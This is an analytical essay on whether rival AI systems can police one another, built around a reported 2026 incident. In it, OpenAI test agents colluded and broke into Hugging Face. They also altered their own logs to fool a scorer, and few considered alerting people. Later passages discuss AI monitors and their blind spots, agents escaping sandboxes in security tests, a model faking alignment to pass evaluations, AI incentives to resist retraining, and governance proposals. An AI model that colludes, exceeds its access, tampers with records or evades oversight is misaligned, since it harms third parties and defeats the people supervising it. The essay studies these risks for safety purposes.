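Nobody designed the events of July 2026 to test how AI systems treat their peers, so they are more natural evidence in that respect. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with tasks they could not honestly complete.

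METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

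Most of the attackers seem to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and they hoped to learn how to fool it.

METR found only a few explicit trades among these agents, whereas theorists who worry about collusion often imagine superintelligent systems bargaining over how to divide the world. Agents gave their discoveries away and took on work that others assigned. Some ruined their own chances of completing their task to get information for the rest. METR did not notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

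However, about 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The agents also had similar tasks and an open channel between them. Eric Drexler lists similar goals, similar histories and free communication among the conditions that make collusion easier. The incident supports his list, but it does not show that unrelated AI systems would also collude.

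After one agent accidentally posed as another, some agents started signing their messages with cryptographic keys to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Brin wants AI systems to have verified identities so that others can hold them responsible, but these agents used verified identities to decide whose orders to follow while they broke the rules.

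At least 20% of the agents also showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in some places, though METR found only small-scale attempts. The agents were apparently trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. A market that relies on unalterable logs, as Google DeepMind's researchers propose, would need to protect those logs from the agents whose actions they record.

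### Did any agent object or raise the alarm?

A few agents did object, as METR's findings show.

| Conduct | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the main message board | about 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | about 700 |
| Considered alerting people | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted people | none found |

Some of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack had stopped running before it began, so not all of them were objectors. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's running systems, but continued to use stolen credentials.

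In one case, an agent did restrain another. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the plan had earlier found the stolen credentials that the attackers used. So these agents could enforce a standard on each other, but that standard allowed breaking into a company's computers.

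Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but gave the behaviour of its peers, whose presence is supposed to discourage misconduct, as a reason to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR searched all its records for agents that had considered alerting people to what other agents were doing. The few it found gave reasons for not doing so, such as that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and none of them looked for a way. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

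This reporting rate is lower than the one in twenty that the earlier deterrence model used as its pessimistic case. But nobody had told these agents to report misconduct, given them an obvious way to do it or offered them a reward. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest after researchers changed whom they worked for and how they earned their fees. Nobody has tried an equivalent change on these agents, so the incident doesn't show how they would behave if they had incentives to report.

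### How well have AI monitors done?

People had warning of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were already using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led them to take a compromised service offline, and tests resumed two days later. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in.

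Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since staff had seen the message board two weeks before the attack. Reports from AI peers would have the same problem if the people who received them did not grasp their importance.

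OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI had turned some off to measure what the models could do. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on a set of records from the incident and concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In other tests, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and set-up could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

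This is encouraging, but the company was assessing its own product and already knew what to look for. Running a monitor on records of known misconduct shows how much of it the monitor detects, but not how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one run in a thousand is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Fewer than one alert in ten would be genuine, and staff might begin to dismiss the alerts.

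OpenAI now plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves them. An automatic pause would reduce the danger that people ignore a correct warning, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive, because each one could stop legitimate work.

METR's own investigation was a large test of AI checking AI. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. METR says an investigation like this would have been impossible in that time without AI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so copies of the model helped expose misconduct by other copies.

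But the AI analysts made many mistakes. When METR had them search for agents that had considered alerting people, they returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. Their search for altered records found 96 but missed others. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analyst described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by METR to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the action sound too worrying.

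This leniency resembles the bias that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges, but it could have another cause, such as a general tendency to trust whatever a document says. Giving the same records to models from several developers would help tell these explanations apart. METR saw no specific sign that its analysts were lying but could not rule this out.

The investigators caught these errors because they could still read selected passages and question the analysts' conclusions. They already found this difficult because the agents' messages were cryptic and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages. People might be unable to tell a fair summary of a superintelligence's work from a lenient one.

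### From copies to rivals

Brin's arrangement remains largely untested. It calls for separate AI systems that compete to expose one another, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model with a common aim. The models in the peer-preservation studies were not competing with the models they protected, and Goel's judges gained nothing by being strict.

Researchers could test something much closer to his proposal with present systems. They could put agents from several developers to work on a shared project and secretly instruct a few to cheat. Agents that correctly reported cheating would gain computing time, and those that made false accusations would lose some. The researchers could vary whether the agents could talk privately and see how many made deals. The Hugging Face agents often considered how much of their computing budget remained before they took a risk,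 so such a reward might well influence them.

Good results would support using peer regulation for AI systems of roughly present ability. They would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the researchers would know which systems had cheated and could check every accusation.

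## Could people avoid the problem by not building superintelligence?

Researchers cannot observe whether rival superintelligent systems restrain one another until such systems exist, and by then it might be too late to act on a bad result. People could instead decline to build a superintelligence, at least until they know how to control one. They would be acting while they still own the computers and can switch them off, so nobody would have to outwit a cleverer machine. But every developer capable of building a superintelligence would have to hold back. In 2026 the leading companies showed only that they can stop their own training for a few weeks.

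### Limits on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets out one of the fullest plans for prevention. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A Go program can beat every living player but can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts without supervision, but only on roads, and a chatbot can discuss any subject but responds only when prompted. Aguirre accepts systems like these, but he wants governments to stop developers from combining all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people, because such a system could replace people outright.

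In practice the bar would work like a licensing requirement. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before they began, which nobody can do at present.

Inspectors need something they can measure, and Aguirre chooses computing power. Developers would report in standard units how many calculations they use to train and run their models, and technical checks would confirm the reports. Governments would set hard caps on both. The training cap would limit a system's ability, and the running cap would limit its speed, so that it could not do years' worth of human thinking in a week. Aguirre would enforce the caps partly by having the handful of companies that make the specialised chips add security features like those in a modern phone.

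A cap on training computation favours the inspector at first, because a small site would take years to reach it. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. A site with 100,000 chips reaches the limit in 29 days, while a site with 1,000 chips needs almost eight years. But algorithms improve, and by the measure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the computing needed to match an old language model fell by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that rate also held for new models, a system that once took the full 10²⁶ calculations would become much quicker to train.

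| Chips at the site | At the start | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 6 months | 1 month |

Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

A limit on what a model can do would not go out of date in this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers such limits to caps on computing, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, an official agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators would block the training or use of any model that crossed one without a matching gain in safety. Amodei does not say what the thresholds should be. Developers also may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so regulators may be too late to block its training.

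OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, also calls for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. They would relax the limits as safety measures and people's own abilities improve. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower.

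Developers can track perplexity during training, which helps with the problem of timing. But it is an incomplete guide, because further training with rewards, or more time to think about each answer, can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it.

Aguirre would add a financial deterrent. Anyone who developed a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had taken every precaution. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt. Amodei, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. If a careful developer's system still had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, strict liability would add $1 billion to the expected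 cost of building it, and Amodei's rule would add nothing. Both rules are weakest at deterring the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Building only limited systems

Aguirre does not want to halt AI research. He thinks developers could get most of the benefits from what he calls Tool AI, systems that may be very capable but lack the triple combination. Such tools could speed up medicine and science while people kept making the decisions. He leaves open building more independent systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and knows how to do it safely.

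But users can restore the missing property. Someone who connects a chatbot to a bank account and a program that repeatedly prompts it for its next step has made it more autonomous without training anything. Several narrow tools can also together form a general one, as Tomašev and colleagues warn about their "patchwork" AGI. Aguirre's rules would have to cover these combinations as well as single models.

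Companies have a strong reason to build AI that can replace workers. Aguirre points out that by automating human labour, the winners of the race for AGI would capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. If companies instead used tools that need skilled operators, they would still have to pay much of their wage bill. His liability rules are partly meant to make such tools the more profitable choice.

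In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a limited system called "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Asked about a new drug, it might put the chance of liver damage at 12%, but it would have no goal of its own that testing the drug could advance. If the design works, the argument from instrumental convergence largely doesn't apply, because a system that pursues no goal has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

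A user could still ask the system which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, take that action and ask again. This loop would be an agent even though the AI inside it was not. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guard that blocks an agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. The guard would have to track the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions just below the limit has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

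Unlike the rivals in David Brin's scheme, such a guard would have no goals that another AI could offer to advance. That would remove one motive for collusion, though the guard might still share the agent's blind spots.

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher of science, proposes that an AI write fixed programs for people to check and run, rather than act directly. A hospital could ask for a program that orders medicines, spend six months examining it and install it only when satisfied. The program would not change to get round the rules during the examination, and the examiners could reject any program too complicated to check. The halting-problem proof does not rule this out, since people need to verify only the programs they choose to run.

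Requiring programs to be readable would limit their usefulness. A readable program may be able to order medicines by rule, but nobody has managed to write one that converses as well as a language model does. If the AI delivers another large neural network instead, the examiners will again have a system they cannot read. The AI might also hide a fault, and overseers did poorly at finding hidden faults in the Backdoor Code game. If only a superintelligence could write the programs people want, they would still have to build one, though Rivelli's plan would govern how they use it.

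### Brin's case against a moratorium

Brin thinks no general halt to AI development will hold, and he contrasts AI with the best-known case of a successful research pause. In 1974, biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from Brin's book, credits the pause with producing laboratory procedures that worked for almost half a century. Brin argues that it succeeded because virtually all the major laboratories and their governments agreed, at a time when the important players were few, well known and open about their work.

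Brin finds none of those conditions in AI. Some developers expect trillions in profit, and others hope to become the founding masters of a new world. He also suspects that Wall Street trading houses fund secret AI research, and he imagines hidden laboratories in the Himalayas, Siberia and the Gobi. He argues that a forced halt would drive talented researchers to such places. He cites the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom American anti-communists drove out in the 1950s and who then built up China's missile programme.

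Qian's case is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a moratorium, because officials had accused him personally of disloyalty. A researcher barred from training the largest models could stay in the country and work on medicine. Brin also overstates the contrast with 1975. Frontier developers are still few and well known, since hardly anyone else can afford to train the largest models. He is right that today's developers are less open and have far more money at stake.

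The expense also partly eases the worry about secret laboratories. A modern AI chip draws over a kilowatt once cooling is included, so 100,000 of them need about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A government could hide the purpose of such a site, but it would struggle to hide the buildings, the power lines and the purchase of the chips. A site with 1,000 chips would be easier to hide because it would fit inside an ordinary warehouse, and the table above shows why sites that small might eventually matter.

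Aguirre compares his plan with the control of nuclear weapons, which has never required rivals to trust one another. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Several of those never joined the treaty against its spread, and North Korea left, but inspections and control over nuclear materials made it much harder for other countries to build the bomb. The treaty against biological weapons, by contrast, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

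Training a large AI model is like enriching uranium, because it takes rare equipment at a site that is hard to hide. A finished model is more like a germ, because a thief can copy it and carry it away. It therefore makes more sense to control training than to try to recover models afterwards.

The nuclear comparison fails in one respect, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough for disaster. In Brin's view, a broken moratorium could be worse than none, because if every law-abiding developer had stopped, the one that cheated would own a superintelligence with no rivals of similar strength to check it. The best reply is that the cheater would have to work in secret with fewer chips, which would give others more time to find and stop it.

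Aguirre agrees with Brin that the race is hard to leave. Keep The Future Human's chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways the race can end: the racers stop by agreement or under outside force, one of them wins and stops the rest, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects a would-be winner to provoke attacks from rivals who foresee their own defeat. Brin hopes for the last ending, with many systems of equal strength. Aguirre thinks it leads to war or to AI taking over, so he favours agreement despite the difficulty.

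### What developers and governments have done

Calls for prevention increased from October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, and by autumn its title had become a common phrase for slowing AI without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

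By then OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

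OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

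As of December 2026, Anthropic is still delaying the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. It has moved the start from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wants better alignment and better protection against theft of the model first. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he has moved dozens of engineers to that work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him.

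| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests with agents |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

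Anthropic is also trying a shorter pause. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. If each generation took four months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and 90 days by 75%. Such pauses directly interrupt the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, though developers could offset a short one by working faster between pauses.

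Governments have not gone as far. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how capable a model may become. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators (outside experts with the same access as an employee) and that Anthropic has begun working with some. The blogger thezvi doubts that the evaluators have as much access as the companies promised, because the companies also want to protect trade secrets.

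The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay but still wants America to restrict chip exports to China. A cap on computing would require each country to count the other's chips, which the hotline does not let them do.

### How much the pauses prove

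The pauses show that companies can stop unilaterally, at least for a matter of weeks, although Aguirre writes in the chapter on the race that no participant can. OpenAI stopped twice, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic began its delay in the month it first sold shares to the public.

A developer that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks. After a six-month pause, it would be three months behind and have less influence over what anyone built next.

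The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

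Neither company accepts a general halt. OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, but considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He promises to stop if he changes his mind about safety. As thezvi objects, he explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he was wrong.

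thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would separate two disagreements. Someone who thinks a pause infeasible could be won over by reliable inspection of data centres in America and China. Someone who thinks it undesirable would go on building even if every rival had verifiably stopped.

The developers in all three pauses wanted to pause. Amodei says only law can secure wide compliance, and OpenAI admits that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A harder test would require outside inspectors to confirm that several developers in at least two countries had halted their largest training runs, including one developer that would have preferred to continue.

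## What else could protect people once oversight has failed?

If developers go ahead and build a superintelligence, people may have to live with a system they cannot supervise. At least four things other than peer regulation might protect them then, although the argument for peer regulation assumes that nothing else would. Developers could give the system good goals before it runs, or build one guardian AI to stop anyone from making a dangerous one. Lawmakers could give AI systems more to gain from peace with people than from conflict. People could try to keep up by merging with machines. All four need work that people can do only while they are still in charge.

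### Goals set in advance

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, doubts that people can dominate a superintelligence. He predicts that AI could one day control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old (Shibu, 2025). According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He wants developers to give such systems something like a mother's instinct to care for her infant. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with*, Rogelberg (2025) explains that people would then take the role of the baby instead of trying to dominate the machine. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can still make her act. The same Fortune article reports that Hinton can cite no other case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

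Hinton also responds to the worry that a superintelligence might rewrite itself and discard the instinct. He thinks most caring systems would not want to, because they would not want people to die. Here, part of the argument from instrumental convergence works in people's favor. A system has a reason to protect whatever goals it has, since it is less likely to achieve them if someone changes them. But a system with slightly wrong goals has the same reason. An AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom might lock them indoors, and would resist any attempt to make it value freedom.

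Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, is meant to prevent this. It differs from what Hinton describes, because a good mother does not let a toddler overrule her about crossing the road. A corrigible AI would stop when people told it to, even if it thought they were making a mistake, so developers who got its goals slightly wrong could fix them. But corrigibility protects people only if somebody knows when to intervene, and once oversight has failed, people may be unable to tell a harmful plan from a good one. They could still react to harmful results, such as food shortages, as long as the AI had not hidden them and the damage was reversible.

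A caring AI might accept correction voluntarily, but that could depend on how good people's judgment is. Stuart Russell has argued that a machine unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because they may know something it doesn't. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare and has a plan with a 90% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 points of harm. If it acts without asking, the expected benefit is 7 points. If it first asks a person who always judges plans correctly, the expected benefit rises to 9, because the person blocks the plan when it is harmful. But if the person is right only 60% of the time, they would often block good plans and sometimes approve bad ones, and the expected benefit would fall to 4.6, so the AI would do more good by not asking.

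An AI that defers to people only because their advice is useful will stop deferring when they can no longer judge its plans, which is when they would most need it to defer. To prevent this, developers would have to make deference a separate priority that outranks doing good, as Nayebi does with his weighted rewards. But the AI would then also obey a foolish or malicious order to stop.

Whichever aim developers choose, they have to verify that they have achieved it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two experiments in which training went wrong. In one, designers who wanted an AI to learn to race a boat rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course, so it drove in circles and hit the same balloons again and again. In the other, researchers wanted an AI to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. When they moved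 it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting the now useless shields. It had learned to pursue shields for their own sake, although its behaviour in training had given no sign of this.

Testing would reveal such a mistake only if the tests included a world without monsters. The equivalent test for a superintelligence would require a world in which it could take control, and nobody can safely set one up. Running more of the usual tests would not make up for this. An AI that misbehaves once in 10,000 cases still has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without misbehaving, and one that knows it is being tested could have a better chance. Salib and Goldstein mention a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately given bad goals. It decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations.

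Researchers could look inside the system to find its goals without relying on its behaviour. They could also check the goals of a weaker system that they still understand, and then try to preserve those goals as it becomes more capable. Both methods would have to work before oversight failed, and in the second, the goals would have to survive every later change to the system. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) thought the most promising long-term approaches were value learning, in which a machine works out what people value from evidence, and designs that resemble the human mind. They also pass on a warning that a machine simply told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to make them want things that are easy to provide.

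Hinton's mother-and-baby comparison offers little help with verifying an AI's motives. Babies don't need to verify that their mothers care about them, because evolution selected for parental care over a vast number of generations in which neglected infants were less likely to survive. Developers of the first superintelligence might get only one attempt to instill that kind of care.

### A single guardian

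In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a paper on whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, describes the nanny as an AI short of superintelligence, connected to a worldwide surveillance system, that would stop anyone it caught working on a "seed AI". A seed AI could improve itself until it became a superintelligence.

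The guardian would enforce the kind of prevention that treaties attempt, but it would act before a developer finished a seed AI rather than rely on punishment afterwards. Cortese points out that a developer who had finished one might be too powerful to punish. A guardian with no equals would also avoid several dangers of peer regulation, because it would have no rivals to fight or form a cartel with.

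Governments would have to agree on the guardian's powers, connect it to the world's data centres and give it a way to shut them down before anyone else built a superintelligence. They would also have to decide how capable to make it. A guardian only slightly better than people at finding secret laboratories would be easier for people to inspect, but if it missed one, it might be unable to stop a superintelligence built there. A much stronger guardian would be better able to stop it, but would itself be a superintelligence that people had to worry about.

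If the guardian had the wrong goals, or the officials who ran it used it against their opponents, no other AI would be strong enough to intervene. Whether several rival systems would be safer depends on how easily one bad system can do irreparable harm. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One guardian | 5% |
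| Five equals, if any one dangerous system can cause disaster | 23% |
| Five equals, if one sound system can hold off the rest | about 1 in 3 million |

Someone therefore has a reason to prefer a guardian if they think attack will be much easier than defence, and peers if they think the opposite. The last figure is far too optimistic for systems that share training methods, because one flaw could affect all five.

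A defender of the guardian could propose giving it a narrow job. It might be allowed to switch off a data centre but not to run hospitals or settle disputes, and it might have to give up its powers after a fixed term. A narrow job leaves less room for harm, but an AI able to stop everyone else's computers could presumably also stop anyone who tried to enforce the limits. People would be relying on its willingness to stand down, so its goals would have to be right.

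Cortese objects to rule by a single agent even if its goals are right. His main target is a more ambitious guardian that MIRI once hoped to build. It would have worked out what humanity would want if people were smarter and found it easier to agree, and acted on that. Cortese argues that people value deciding things for themselves, so an entity that decides their fate wrongs them, however kindly it does so. This objection is much weaker against a guardian that only stops people from building superintelligence, since people already let governments forbid private nuclear weapons. However, people might not be able to remove the guardian, as they usually can a government.

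### Law and trade between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems some of the legal rights of companies. They assume that developers have failed to give those systems the right goals. Under their proposal, AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein imagine a company whose AI has goals that overlap 40% with the company's. The company would gain by replacing it with an AI whose goals overlap 80%, and the police and courts would back the company's right to do so. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to shut it down sooner. Threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

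The table gives the payoffs for one side, and the same numbers apply to the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so a company that retrains its AI counts as attacking it.

| This side's choice | If the other side attacks | If the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Keep the peace without trading | 0 | 3,000 |
| Keep the peace and trade under contracts | 0 | 3 for each deal, as long as trade lasts |

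Without contracts, people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual attack. Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted could bring peace, but it would be fragile. Salib and Goldstein consider a case in which people respect that right but still make an AI work for them, so people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. But if defeating a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both sides. People would also give something up every day that they respected the right, so an AI would have good reason to expect them to go back on it.

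A mutual promise not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, ordinary deals instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, a court could make it pay. Each deal is worth only 3 points to each side, but 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 points a successful attack would bring. Both sides then have a reason to keep trading, as long as each expects the other to do the same.

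That total doesn't discount gains that arrive late or may never arrive. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But it could also make attacking the better choice even with no limit on the number of deals. If every deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trade is 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000 points, and attacking is better. With these payoffs, trade is better only if the chance is below 0.06%. The result also depends on trade having no known end. If both sides knew that people would have nothing to offer after 2060, the AI would have no reason to keep the peace beyond that date. People would expect an attack then and might try to strike earlier, and the AI would expect that too.

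Much therefore depends on how long people have something to trade. They could sell land, machines and raw materials, but only once. After that they would need to sell their work to systems that could do all of it better. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its computers and use its own time for something more valuable.

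This works only if people do not use up the resources the AI is short of. Suppose a maintenance job takes a robot one hour of computer-chip time and 2 units of energy. A person doing the same job needs no chip time but uses 10 units of energy on food, heating and transport.

| What is scarce | Cost of using the robot | Cost of supporting the person |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (100 points per chip-hour, 1 per unit of energy) | 102 | 10 |
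| Energy (1 point per chip-hour, 100 per unit of energy) | 201 | 1,000 |

The person costs less than the robot when chips are scarce, but keeping the person alive costs five times as much as using the robot when energy is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might instead build fusion reactors, which would make chips scarce again. That is possible, but more chips would need more energy, so the energy shortage could return.

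Comparative advantage also shows only that an AI can find it cheaper to hire people than to do their work itself, not that hiring them is better than taking what they own. To argue that it is better, Salib and Goldstein point to what a war would destroy. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40%. A settlement would save the 20%, so it could give both sides more than they expect from war. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, though, it can expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. At 99%, people can expect less than 1%. Both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting, but the AI could insist on one that leaves people very little.

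Salib and Goldstein admit that the incentives disappear if an AI can win a war against people while losing almost nothing and needs nothing from them. If the first systems people consider for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI could far exceed human ability without reaching this point, since people could still destroy resources in a war and might still do useful work.

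Rights could help an AI gain power, because property can buy computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would be forbidden to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI gain power, even if the breach had not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems broad rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve themselves.

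These duties are meant to protect people after oversight has failed, but they still depend on someone being able to enforce them. Courts could still settle simple disputes, such as whether a person received a vaccine that works. Finding out whether an AI is hiding a weapons project in its accounts would be much harder, and other AI systems might have to do the checking.

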